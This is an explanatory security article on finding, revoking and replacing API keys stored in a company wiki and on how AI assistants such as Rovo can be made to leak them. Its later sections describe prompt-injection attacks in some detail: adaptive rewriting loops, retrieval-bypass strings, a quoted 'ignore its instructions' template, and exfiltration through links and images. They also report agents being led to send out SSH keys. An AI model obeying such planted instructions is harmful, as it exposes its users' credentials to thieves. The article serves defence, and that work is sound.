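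The results file shows where the keys are but doesn't contain them. Atlassian suggests importing it into Jira to assign the work. If all staff can open those tickets, Rovo can read them too, and an intruder could ask it for the list. The company should restrict the Jira project before importing the file.

To stop repeated false alarms, administrators can exclude a page from a particular detection in Guard. Atlassian's *Exclude pages from content scanning detections* gives the example of a page of test credit card numbers. Excluding a page of sample API keys is riskier, because Guard would not raise an alert if somebody later added a real key.

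Clearing the backlog can take much longer than checking the alerts. GitHub needed nine months to get its own secret scanning alerts down to zero.

### Estimate how many keys the scanner missed

In practice, the company doesn't know that it has 120 keys, so after finding 102, it can't tell that 18 are missing. It can estimate the total from a list of keys compiled without the scanner. Suppose that before the scan, engineers name 40 pages that they know contain one key each. If the scanner finds 34 of those keys, its recall is about 85 percent, and the estimated total is 102 ÷ 0.85 = 120.

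A list of 40 keys gives only a rough estimate of recall. The true figure could reasonably be anywhere from 71 to 93 percent, so the scanner may have missed as few as 8 keys or as many as 42. The engineers' list may also be unrepresentative, because people remember the keys they use and forget the one in a screenshot from five years ago. The scanner has therefore probably missed more keys than the estimate suggests.

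A second scanner could provide the list instead, but two scanners that rely on similar patterns tend to miss the same keys. Each would then find most of what the other found, so the comparison would overstate the share of stored keys that each one catches.

Reading a random sample of pages avoids this problem but takes a lot of work. Ahmed and colleagues checked 500 random issue reports by hand and found no secrets that their patterns had missed. With none found in 500, up to about 0.6 percent of reports could still contain a missed secret. Across their 50,680 reports, that would be about 300 secrets, or 5 percent of the total.

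Keys are much rarer in the invented company's wiki. With 18 missed keys among 40,000 pages, a random sample of 500 would contain none of them about 80 percent of the time, so the company could conclude very little from finding none. Sampling only the engineering pages works better. If 15 of the missed keys were on those 6,000 pages, the chance that a sample of 500 would contain none of them would fall to about 27 percent. The readers would also have to notice the keys, which most participants in the browser extension study failed to do at least once.

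## Revoke the keys and give software another way to get them

An API key still works after someone deletes it from a wiki page. Anyone who has a copy can use it until the company revokes it, which means telling the service that issued the key to stop accepting it.

### Why deleting the text is not enough

A key that has been on a page for months probably has copies elsewhere, such as the page history, an index, a stored Rovo chat or the emails Confluence sends to colleagues who follow the page. HashiCorp's *Remediate leaked secrets*, a guide from the maker of a widely used vault, adds backups and logs to the list. Nobody can be sure of finding every copy, but revoking the key makes them all useless at once.

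AI agents have created another way for keys to get into logs and chats. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, studied add-on packages for agents, known as skills, and traced 73.5 percent of the vulnerabilities they found to debug logging. A programmer might print a key to check that the program has loaded it. When an agent runs that program, the surrounding software copies the output into the model's context.

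Owners who delete an exposed key from a page often don't revoke it. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched about 10 million websites, found 1,748 working keys and emailed the owners they could reach. Two weeks later, the number of keys still exposed had fallen by 50 percent, from 1,405 to 706, but the number that still worked had fallen by only 26 percent, from 1,175 to 865. After almost six months, 660 still worked. (The starting figures differ, probably because some services blocked the researchers' checks.) Some owners may have thought deletion was enough, while others may have used one key in so many places that revoking it would have been disruptive. Owners of wiki pages may be even more inclined to stop at deletion, because a page that only colleagues can open feels safer than a public website.

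### The order of work

For a key that programs still use, this order avoids most outages:

1. Find the key's owner and every program that uses it.
2. Issue a replacement and store it in a vault.
3. Switch each program to the replacement and check that it works.
4. Revoke the old key.
5. Redact the page and its earlier versions.
6. Leave a note on the page that says where in the vault the replacement is.

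Finding the programs that use the key usually takes the longest. HashiCorp suggests looking in the company's configuration database, if it has one that records which systems depend on which. The issuing service's log is better evidence, since it may show when somebody last used the key and from which address. Believing that nobody uses a key is a reason to revoke it, because nothing will break if that's true. The intruder who got into Cloudflare in 2023 used credentials that staff had wrongly thought were unused.

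Many services let an account have two working keys at once, so programs can move to the new one at different times. A shared password usually has only one valid value, so every program that still has the old one fails as soon as somebody changes it, and the owner has to plan a short interruption. If the programs already fetch the password from a vault, they get the new value at the next request, although a program that keeps a copy in memory may need a restart. HashiCorp's example commands for this step generate a new password and save it in the vault. Somebody also has to change the password in the database or service itself. Otherwise, the programs will fetch a password that doesn't work, and the stolen one will still work.

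Security teams call this whole replacement process "rotation", and it is easy to stop before revoking the old key. *SUDP* (2026), a proposed protocol for letting agents use secrets, requires revocation as part of rotation. If the old key isn't revoked, someone who stole it has the same access as someone who stole the new one.

A company can check the result against the scoring rules in *Signed RL Environments* (2026), which describes training tasks for AI agents. In one task, a billing service's API key has leaked and the agent must replace it. The agent gets full credit only if the leaked key no longer works, the billing service has exactly one active key, the programs that used the old key still run, and no other credential has changed. The new key must also go straight from the service that issues it to the place that stores it, without ever appearing on the screen, in a command or in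 the agent's report. That last rule is just as useful for people, because an engineer who pastes the new key into a ticket to show that the work is done recreates the original problem.

The note on the page matters for the same reason. In the study by Demir and colleagues, the number of exposed keys rose again from 706 to 1,019 within six months, which the researchers attribute to accidental re-exposure. On a wiki, an engineer who finds the key missing may ask a colleague for it and paste it back. The note should name the vault entry and the team that grants access to it. A runbook can also include a command that fetches the key from the vault and passes it directly to the program that needs it, so engineers can still copy the command in an emergency without the key being on the page.

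### When to revoke first and accept an outage

Security guides disagree about how soon to revoke a key. GitHub's checklist puts revoking or rotating the key before updating the systems that use it, while GitGuardian advises readers not to revoke anything until they know what will break. GitHub's order suits a key that is on a public website or in an attacker's hands, because a thief can use it during any preparation. If only colleagues could read the key and there is no sign of misuse, there is usually time to prepare first.

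A rough calculation helps with the cases in between. Suppose an orderly switch of the payments programs would take two days. Revoking the key at once would stop payments for an hour and cost $20,000, and a thief with the key could do $2 million of damage. Revoking at once is cheaper if the chance that a thief uses the key during those two days is above 1 percent (20,000 ÷ 2,000,000). The chance is probably lower than that for a key that has sat unnoticed on an internal page for three years. It is much higher if the service's log shows requests from an unfamiliar address, or if an employee has just clicked a link like RovoBlast's. The company should then revoke the key immediately and repair the programs afterwards.

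If the service allows it, a key's owner can restrict the key within minutes to requests from the company's own servers, so that programs keep running while the team prepares the switch. A thief elsewhere can then no longer use the key, though an intruder on one of those servers still can.

These steps work better if people have practised them. According to GitGuardian, 40 percent of organisations take weeks or more to revoke API keys, and only 20 percent have a formal process for it. GitGuardian published the figures to promote its own one-click revocation feature, so they deserve some caution. A company can measure its own speed by replacing one unimportant key and timing each step.

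### What redaction in Atlassian Guard removes

An administrator with Guard Premium can redact a key from the alert about it. Guard deletes the text and replaces it with a solid bar whose length doesn't reveal the length of the key. According to Atlassian's *Redact sensitive data from Confluence*, the administrator can do this even without permission to open the page, and sees only the few words around the key. Guard notifies the person who published or last updated the page and names the administrator.

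By default, Guard redacts only the current version of a Confluence page. The administrator can also delete the earlier versions that contain the key. Atlassian's *What happens when data is redacted or deleted?* warns that this removes those versions completely, including every other edit in them and the record of who made it, so it is best to find out first who added the key and who might know what uses it. In Jira, redaction covers the ticket's history as well as its fields and comments.

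Administrators can restore redacted text only through Guard's API and only within 30 days. They can't restore deleted page versions. Atlassian said nobody could undo a redaction when it announced the feature, but its current help pages give the 30-day limit. If an administrator can restore a redacted key, Atlassian must still have a copy, but revoking the key makes that copy harmless.

Redaction also doesn't reach whiteboards, databases, space descriptions or text that some third-party add-ons insert, and comments aren't on Atlassian's list of places it covers in Confluence. Guard can't redact part of an attachment, so the administrator has to delete the whole file, which also removes it from earlier versions of the page. The deleted file, too, can be restored only within 30 days. A redaction can fail if an item contains too many copies of the key or has inconsistent formatting. Someone then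 has to remove the text by hand and delete the old versions separately.

Large clean-ups are awkward. *Enhancing Guard Detect*, a request for bulk redaction on Atlassian's public tracker, describes administrators opening each alert in turn. Atlassian's *Remediate data found by a content scan* suggests writing a script that reads the results file from a full-site scan and redacts each item through the API, and warns that a mistake in the script could delete other data. In the invented company, 153 of the 255 alerts were false, so a script run on the unsorted file would redact more harmless text than keys. Someone should first remove the false alarms, then try the script on a few pages, and leave page histories unchanged until the results look right.

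### What each replacement still allows a thief to do

If the company only moves each key to a new place, it still has to protect the same keys. Several alternatives to these keys make a stolen credential less useful.

| Replacement | What it prevents | What a thief can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Vault entry | Reading the key on a page | Use any copy until someone revokes the key, or read it through an account that may open the entry |
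| Key with narrow rights | Actions outside those rights | Everything the key permits, for as long as it works |
| Token that expires within an hour | Using an old copy | Act quickly, or get new tokens with a stolen refresh token |
| Workload identity | Stealing a stored key, because there is none | Take over the program and act as it |

A vault encrypts secrets, checks who is asking for them and keeps a record. Once a key has been moved there, an assistant that searches the wiki no longer finds it. The key itself is unchanged, though, and programs often put it somewhere unsafe after fetching it. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) found that many frameworks for building agents tell developers to keep API keys unencrypted in environment variables, settings that any code in the same program can read. A vault also puts many keys in one place. In June 2024, the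 AI platform Hugging Face disclosed that it had detected unauthorised access to secrets that customers had stored for their hosted applications, and advised those affected to replace them.

Narrow rights limit the damage from a leaked key, provided the owner knows what those rights are. One company told Demir and colleagues that a key on its website could only add records to one data stream, so a thief could only send junk or run up costs. That is a defensible choice, but other owners who made similar claims were wrong. A developer of radio transmitter firmware used by drone and toy manufacturers thought an exposed key could only read public code. The key actually had full access to the code, so a thief could have changed what went into the devices.

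Permissions can also be too coarse to express what the owner wants. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a permission to send email that doesn't restrict the recipient or the content. An assistant with that permission can send a summary to the boss or a contract to a stranger.

Short lifetimes limit how long a thief can use a stolen token, even when nobody notices the theft. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft for the US standards agency NIST, recommended that access tokens generally be valid for no more than one hour. NIST (2026) published the final guidance in September. The draft notes that many services check only a token's signature, without asking the issuer, so the issuer can't always cancel a token before it expires, even when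 the company knows it was stolen.

Programs get a new access token by presenting a refresh token, which may be valid for much longer. A thief who copies the refresh token can keep getting new access tokens, so refresh tokens need the same protection as API keys. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend extra controls for refresh tokens that programs use, including proof of possession where possible. This requires the program to show that it also holds a separate cryptographic key, so a copied refresh token won't work by itself.

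A vault can apply the same idea to databases and cloud accounts. It creates a credential when a program requests one and automatically revokes it after a set time. HashiCorp's *Well-Architected Framework* points out that each program gets a different credential. If one leaks, the log shows which program it came from, which would be impossible with a shared password.

### How a program can prove what it is

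A program that fetches its keys from a vault needs a way into the vault. If it uses a password, the company has to store that password somewhere, and the wiki is an obvious place. Workload identity avoids this by having the computer that runs the program confirm the program's identity to the vault.

*Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) describes how SPIRE, free software for this purpose, works. A central server issues signed identity documents. A small helper program on each machine first proves to the server which machine it is on, for example with a document from the cloud provider. When another program on that machine requests an identity, the helper uses the operating system or the container platform to identify the program, then gives it the matching document. The program doesn't need a password to make the request, so engineers have nothing to write down. According to *AI Identity*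 (2026), programs can exchange such a document directly for access to HashiCorp's vault from version 1.21 on, and the payments company Block runs a full system of this kind in production.

A thief who takes over the program can still use its identity. AI agents that run commands are a particular concern, since planted instructions could make an agent run a command that requests the identity document. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) therefore recommends turning off the automatic delivery of access tokens to the sandboxes where agents run code. Workload identity also establishes only which program is asking, so the company still has to decide what that program may do in each service.

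The biggest practical obstacle to replacing API keys is that the service being called has to support the alternative. The large cloud providers do, but many smaller services offer only API keys. For those, the best option is usually to keep a key with narrow permissions in a vault and rotate it regularly.

### A key copied today and tried tomorrow

Suppose a thief copies a credential from a wiki page at a random moment during its lifetime and tries it later, and nobody revokes it in the meantime. The chance that it still works is 1 − (waiting time / lifetime), or zero if the wait is longer than the lifetime.

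| Lifetime | Tried after five minutes | Tried after a day |
|---|---|---|
| One year | More than 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 30 days | More than 99.9% | 97% |
| One hour | 92% | 0% |

Cutting a key's lifetime from a year to a month barely reduces the chance that a thief can use it the next day, but it shortens the average time the thief can keep using it from about six months to about two weeks. A one-hour lifetime stops a thief who waits until the next day, but if software tries the key within five minutes of the theft, only 8 percent of attempts fail. An attack through an assistant can easily be that fast, because the attacker's server receives the key as soon as the assistant sends it.

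The assumption of a random moment overstates the thief's chance with a one-hour token, because most wiki pages are more than an hour old and a token pasted there has almost always expired before anyone reads it. A program would need 8,760 of these tokens a year, too many for anyone to keep a page up to date by hand. People therefore have little reason to put credentials in documentation, which may protect the company more than the expiry itself. If somebody also pastes a refresh token that is valid for 30 days, the thief's chance the next day goes back up to 97 percent.

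### Let the agent use a key it never sees

An agent that has a key can both use it and reveal it. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes separating these abilities by having a trusted program hold the key and offer the agent only a limited set of actions.

In the usual arrangement, the agent writes a request without a key and names a connector, such as the one for GitHub. A trusted component outside the agent's sandbox looks up the connector, checks that the request is going to the right service, adds the key and sends the request. The agent gets back the service's response. The key never enters the model's context, so planted instructions can't make the model repeat it. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a version for healthcare, in which a small proxy beside each agent holds the keys and limits the number, size and destination of the agent's requests.

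In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) describe testing a system like this on 27 September. The system was Corvic Security Vault, made by their employer, Corvic AI. In each of two experiments, they gave code in the product's sandbox access to one connector and tried to find its key. They searched the environment variables, 12 files where programs often keep credentials, and the request as the code could see it. They also sent requests to echo services, which return whatever they receive, to check whether the vault had attached the key to a request for the wrong destination. All 16 probes gave the result the researchers had specified in advance. With the GitHub connector, the code made an authenticated request without holding a key.

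The other connector, for the economic data service FRED, didn't work. FRED requires the key in the web address, but the connector was set up to put it in a header, so FRED replied that the key was missing. The researchers count this as a secure failure because nothing leaked. But they had included requests that should succeed in order to show that the vault was attaching the key, and no FRED request succeeded. The lack of leaks with FRED is therefore weaker evidence than the GitHub experiment, where the researchers tried two echo services and one unrelated service, and none received the key.

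The vendor's sixteen probes are a reasonable check that the basic design works, but they don't show that it resists a determined attacker. Kenney and colleagues did not test what happens if the approved service redirects a request to another site, or if an attacker controls the approved service. Either could matter, because the vault sends the real key to that service every time.

The researchers also scored eight threats before and after adding the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from one to five. The scores are their own judgements.

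| Threat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| User pastes a secret into the chat | 25 | 4 |
| Agent sends the key to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| Thief reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Planted instructions | 25 | 12 |
| Connector has excessive rights | 20 | 15 |
| Connector is set up wrongly | 9 | 6 |

Excessive rights have the highest score afterwards. If the payments connector can issue refunds, planted instructions can make the agent refund an attacker even though the key never leaves the vault. Kenney and colleagues recommend separate connectors for reading and writing, fixed rules outside the model that check each request, and a person's approval for transfers and deletions. Approval is worth requiring for refunds, but requiring it for every lookup would make the agent pointless.

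The low score for pasted secrets also depends on people no longer pasting them. Even when a key is in a vault, the assistant can still read any plain-text copy that a colleague has left in a runbook.

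## How far the model can be trusted to refuse planted instructions

Some working keys will remain on pages the assistant can read, because scanners miss a few and colleagues paste in new ones. If planted instructions tell the assistant to fetch one of these keys, the theft fails as long as the model ignores them. The best models now ignore such instructions in most tests, but results vary widely with the task and how hard the attacker tries.

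### Defences that depend on recognising an attack

Developers train models to ignore instructions in retrieved text. OpenAI describes its method in the September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, a report on the model's tests and risks. An automated attacker called GPT-Red writes planted instructions, and the model learns to resist them while still completing legitimate tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack against the older GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human testers. The training is likely to be weakest against attacks unlike any GPT-Red produced.

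Software can also label untrusted text, but Ye and colleagues found that a model may respond to the text's style instead of its label. A related method repeats the user's request after each tool result, but the model may ignore the repeated request too.

A classifier is a separate, usually small model that checks retrieved text for signs of an attack before the main model acts on it. Attacks are hard to detect in support tickets because ordinary tickets are full of requests. "Please look up our settings and send them to me" could be a legitimate request or an attempted theft, depending on what the settings contain. False alarms also create work for staff. If a help desk receives 10,000 tickets a month, five of them with planted instructions, and the classifier catches all five but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, staff would have to review about 105 tickets to find the five attacks. They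 might soon start releasing flagged tickets unread.

Finally, a company or vendor can put rules in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every question. Willison (2026) discusses an assistant with rules against revealing credentials or running commands in response to anything in an email. It used Claude Opus 4.6, and 6,000 attempts to attack it failed, though this may be partly due to the model's training rather than the rules.

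OpenAI tested a written policy more directly by giving models office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, with and without a policy on when to ask for the user's approval. The policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of data exfiltration from 14.1 to 8.8 percent. Astra's rate was 4.3 percent without the policy and 4.5 percent with it. These results suggest that a written rule helps more with models that have a higher rate of exfiltration without one, although the tasks tested confusing situations rather than planted instructions.

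Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested several of these defences on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash in *IterInject*. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks with planted instructions. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, first with the benchmark's own attacks and then with versions that the researchers' software had improved.

| Defence | Benchmark's attacks | Improved attacks |
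|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 47.8% |
| Marking untrusted text | 15.3% | 18.8% |
| Repeating the user's request | 12.7% | 14.9% |
| Classifier | 3.3% | 4.1% |

The classifier did best by a wide margin. However, the software appears to have improved the attacks against the undefended model before trying them against the defences, so an attacker who could practise against the classifier might get past it more often. A different kind of defence, which doesn't need to recognise attacks, kept untrusted content away from the choice of tools and held the success rate of every set of attacks to 0.4 percent.

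### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

A fixed test uses attacks written in advance. An adaptive attacker rewrites the attack based on how the model responds, as a patient thief would.

IterInject automates this. It starts with a collection of disguises for the planted text, such as a system message or a step for recovering from an error. After each attempt, the software records whether the agent carried out all of the instruction, carried out part of it, detected it or ignored it, with a short explanation. A language model uses the full history of attempts to write the next version. When several disguises have failed, the model combines the parts that came closest to working into a new one.

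Chen and colleagues tried this on four models, using AgentDojo and a second benchmark, InjectAgent, in which some attacks require finding private information and sending it out.

| Model | AgentDojo, fixed | AgentDojo, adaptive | InjectAgent data theft, fixed | InjectAgent data theft, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 11.6% | 17.5% | 0% | 22.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 16.1% | 26.5% | 2.3% | 44.5% |
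| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32.9% | 47.8% | 4.7% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 26.3% | 32.4% | 7.0% | 60.2% |

GLM-5.1 resisted every fixed data-theft attack but leaked the data in more than a fifth of cases once the attacker could adapt. Against Qwen, IterInject needed an average of only 2.7 rounds of rewriting per target on InjectAgent.

The researchers also examined Qwen's internals and found something like a threshold. The model was usually confident whether it obeyed or refused, and was uncertain only in borderline cases. This may help explain why a few rewrites can turn a refusal into obedience.

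Attacks succeeded more often in the banking and Slack tasks than in the travel and general office tasks. Chen and colleagues think this is because the planted instructions in the banking and Slack tasks looked more like ordinary user requests. That would put a help desk at higher risk, because a planted instruction to look up a key and put it in a reply resembles its normal work.

The test lets the attacker see the agent's tool calls and their results, which an outsider attacking a company's assistant couldn't do. But someone who can get an account with the same product can practise there first. A more serious limitation is that none of the four models is among the strongest available. The researchers also report success on five of nine targets in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, but they ran it with a MiniMax model instead of Claude, so that result is evidence about the product's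 other protections and not about how well Claude resists.

### Results for the leading models

Planted instructions succeed much less often against the leading models in some settings. The figures below come from tests that the developers ran or commissioned, and some are taken from other people's reports of those tests.

| Model and task | Attempts | Could the attacker adapt? | Attacks that succeeded |
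|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's indirect attacks | Average per attempt | Not stated | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI's indirect attacks | Average per attempt | Not stated | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan's collected attacks | 15 per scenario | No | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan's collected attacks | 15 per scenario | No | 27.0% |
| Claude Fable 5, coding | 200 per scenario | Yes | 0.41% |
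| Claude Opus 4.6, coding with limited tools | 200 | Yes | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 1 | No | 17.8% |
| The same | 200 | Yes | 78.6% |
| The same, with extra safeguards | 200 | Yes | 57.1% |

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports the Sol figure from an OpenAI update of 7 October. Sol's failure rate was almost 14 times Astra's, though both belong to the GPT-6 family, so a company should find out which model its assistant uses. If the vendor switches to a cheaper or faster model, the risk may change even though the customer sees no difference.

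Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, collected its attacks in public contests. In one contest, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models without the user noticing, and every model failed at least once (Dziemian, 2026). The paper on the contest (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes. The result is more credible because the developers helped design a contest in which their own models failed. Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 attacks from its 2026 contests, so the 8.5 percent is the success rate of attacks that people had written for other models.

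How well Opus 4.6 resists planted instructions depends heavily on the task. In Anthropic's evaluation, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a coding setup with a few terminal tools, but attackers usually succeeded when the model operated a computer through the screen. Superalign, a security blog, cites these figures and concludes that a patient attacker will eventually get an agent to obey. That conclusion is too strong for the coding setup, but it is a sensible assumption for an assistant that browses freely.

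Newer Claude models resist planted instructions better. Digital Applied (2026) gives an attack success rate of 0.41 percent for Fable 5 in coding, down from 2.09 percent for Opus 4.8. The headline figure doesn't specify whether 0.41 percent is a share of scenarios, which would mean that almost none fell in 200 attempts, or a share of attempts, in which case more than half of the scenarios could have fallen. Anthropic also reported in June that Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5, had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark.

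The most recent outside evidence on Google's models is PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on models from every provider and describes its benchmark as the only one known to have succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon, which would mean that Gemini withstood the others. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them, but it has also repeatedly shown that it can find them.

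None of the tests in the table involved an assistant that searches a company's wiki. OpenAI used to run a test called "Connectors", which sounds closer. It dropped that test, along with one for search and function-calling (the use of outside tools), because recent models had "saturated" them. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000 on connectors and 0.910 on function-calling. The perfect connectors score fits OpenAI's explanation, but a 9 percent failure rate on function-calling leaves room for improvement that the test could still measure, unless Astra already did considerably better.

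The same model can also look safe in one test and unsafe in another. GPT-5.6 Sol failed against 3.77 percent of OpenAI's indirect attacks. In a separate test, OpenAI let it find a message board with planted instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access, and it obeyed 52 percent of the time, while Astra never obeyed. Neither percentage estimates how often Sol would fail in ordinary use. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the message board test to bring out bad behaviour, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that such percentages count successful attempts in a test environment and don't give the probability of a real breach.

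### One success in a hundred attempts

A small success rate can still favour the attacker, who can keep trying. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 100 attempts, that chance is about 63 percent at a success rate of 1 percent, about 19 percent at Astra's rate of 0.21 percent, and about 95 percent at GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87 percent.

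Attempts aren't independent. If they were, an attacker with a 17.8 percent chance per attempt against Opus 4.6 would have had a 98 percent chance of success after 20 attempts. The measured success rate was 78.6 percent after 200, probably because some scenarios were easy to attack and others resisted almost every attempt. In the extreme case, an average of 1 percent could mean that attacks always succeed in one scenario in 100 and never in the other 99. An attacker limited to one randomly chosen scenario would then still have a 1 percent chance of success after 100 attempts.

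The lack of independence can also help the attacker. IterInject shows that an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next attempt. Employees who use the same assistant also share the same weakness. Sending 100 of them a text that doesn't work achieves little, but a text perfected on a private account may work on the first employee who asks about it, and then on the customers of every other company that uses the product.

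The 6,000 failed attempts that Willison discusses cover only what those people thought of trying. They are therefore weaker evidence than 6,000 independent attempts, which would put the success rate below about 0.05 percent with 95 percent confidence (3 ÷ 6,000). Willison is impressed by the labs' progress but still says the failures provide "no guarantees".

### How often attackers try, and whether the assistant reads their text

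Resistance to planted instructions has improved quickly. OpenAI published its results for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and updated them in August, and by September Astra had reduced the failure rate on OpenAI's own test of indirect attacks from 3.77 to 0.21 percent, an 18-fold drop. On Gray Swan's attacks, however, the rate over 15 attempts fell only about threefold. OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, which also generated the company's own test, so Astra may have become particularly good at resisting that attacker. For jailbreaks, OpenAI guards against this by taking half of its fixed test prompts from an attacker that it kept out of training. It mentions no such split for planted instructions.

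Optimists can also argue that real attacks are rare and crude. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses collected in October 2025 and confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. They found about 15,300 instances in total after adding results from two search engines for internet-connected machines. Just 54 templates accounted for 95 percent of these instances. The most common template was a command for the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers.

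Most of the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues tested weren't meant to steal anything. Site owners had added four-fifths of those in the main collection, often to detect AI systems or keep them away from the site's content. Others were meant to improve somebody's reputation. In tests on 13 models summarising web pages, at most 8 percent of the instructions succeeded, a rate reached with smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the software kept the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 percent. A connector that reduces a document to plain text may therefore remove clues that help the model recognise hidden instructions.

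These figures are reassuring for an assistant that reads random web pages, but less so for one that reads support tickets. The researchers searched for 3,963 known phrases, so they would have missed a carefully disguised attack. A thief who wants one company's payment key can also send the instructions through that company's support form, and so has no reason to put them on a public website.

An attacker also has to get the assistant to read the planted text. Many search systems use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system then picks the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, planted ordinary attack texts in 11 standard document collections and asked natural questions. The search never retrieved the planted texts,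 because genuine documents always matched better.

The researchers then found a way around this. Their software puts a short string of words or word fragments in front of the planted instructions. It generates many random strings, measures how closely the text with each one matches the question, and uses the best to guide the next batch. Ten fragments could be enough, and a string for one question cost as little as $0.21. With these strings, the search retrieved the planted text almost every time, across all 11 collections and 8 embedding models. In one full test, a single email made agents running GPT-4o send out SSH keys, which give access to servers, in more than 80 percent of trials. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one might well have refused, but better training wouldn't have kept the email out of the context, because retrieval doesn't depend on how well the language model resists.

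The attacker still needs access to the right embedding model and must guess what somebody will ask. Rovo's users also have different read permissions, and its software ranks results more than once. Chang and colleagues didn't attack Rovo, so their results don't show how well the method would work there.

In many offices, though, the attacker doesn't need the method. Chang and colleagues criticise earlier experiments as unrealistic because the user asked the agent to deal with the message that contained the attack, but support staff routinely do this. The attacker in the Slack AI demonstration didn't need a special string either, and only had to name the key in a message. The retrieval step therefore protects a wiki search better than it protects a ticket queue or an inbox.

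### The forum answer and whether the problem can be solved

An Atlassian Community article answers "No" to the question of whether a malicious file could trick Rovo, and its argument is better than the bare answer suggests. The article explains that Rovo is the layer around a language model, and that uploaded files go through filtering, scanning and permission checks before the model generates anything. It argues that most public examples of prompt injection don't carry over to Rovo because they assume direct access to a model.

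Such layers can help, as the classifier did in the tests by Chen and colleagues. But the article gives no success rates, and its details are more cautious than its answer. It says suspicious content "may" lead to a refusal and the model "may" ignore a malicious instruction, which describes a defence that usually works. The article was online by 8 April 2026, and on 23 May PromptArmor sent Atlassian its working attack, which used an uploaded file.

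The article advises customers to open a support ticket if they need formal confirmation. An administrator who opens one should ask which model the product uses, who attacked it in testing, how many attempts they had, whether they could adapt their attacks, and whether the test ran in the finished product with its connectors switched on. A single percentage, or just "No", isn't enough to judge how well the model resists planted instructions.

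No defence in this section guarantees that the model will always refuse planted instructions. As David C warned for the National Cyber Security Centre, engineers can make successful attacks rarer but can't rule them out. OpenAI calls Astra its "most robust model to prompt injection to date", but its figures still include successful attacks.

VentureBeat describes a PromptArmor attack on Claude Cowork that stole private data and worked on both the small Claude Haiku and the much stronger Opus 4.5. It is also unsafe to rely on the user to notice when the model fails. Willison objected that it was unfair to tell people who aren't programmers to watch for suspicious actions. Watching the chat wouldn't have helped in PromptArmor's Rovo example, because it showed no trace of the theft.

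Willison still advises against production systems in which prompt injection could cause irreversible damage. The theft of an API key is partly reversible, since the owner can revoke the key but may not be able to undo what the thief has already copied or paid out with it.

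## Limit where the assistant can send data

Even if a model obeys planted instructions and fetches a key, the attacker still needs a way to receive it. Ordinary software can block that transfer without having to recognise an attack. In *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, Willison says that, of the three conditions for theft, a way to send data out is generally the easiest to remove.

### The ways out

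The attacks on Rovo, ChatGPT and Slack AI showed that a web address can carry a key out when the assistant opens a page, the browser loads an image or the employee clicks a link. Link previews in chat can also leak a key. The chat application's own servers fetch the page, so the request may bypass the company's web filter.

According to PromptArmor, some connectors can create sharing links, invite people to files or change who can open them, in addition to writing emails and tickets. An assistant with permission to share files this way could expose a whole runbook without copying any of its text.

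| Way out | Control | Who can apply it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant opens a web address | Allow only listed sites | Administrator or developer, if the product has the setting | Other sites are unavailable |
| The same | Refuse addresses the model composed | Vendor | Some legitimate pages don't open |
| Image in an answer | Block outside images | Vendor, sometimes with a switch for administrators | No pictures from the web |
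| Link that the user clicks | Remove unknown links, or show a warning with the full address | Vendor | Extra clicks, and people get used to warnings |
| Link preview in chat | Turn off previews for the assistant's messages | The assistant's developer, if the chat application allows it | Links appear without a title or picture |
| Browsing agent | Switch it off | Administrator | Staff do the research themselves |
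| Connector that writes | Make it read-only, or require approval | Administrator, in some products | Staff write or check each message |

Other products may have more routes for data to leave. Varonis also lists logs and webhooks (automatic messages from one application to another), and warns that "blocking one exit does not eliminate the risk". It advises customers to switch off browsing agents and integrations that nobody relies on, which is the easiest first step.

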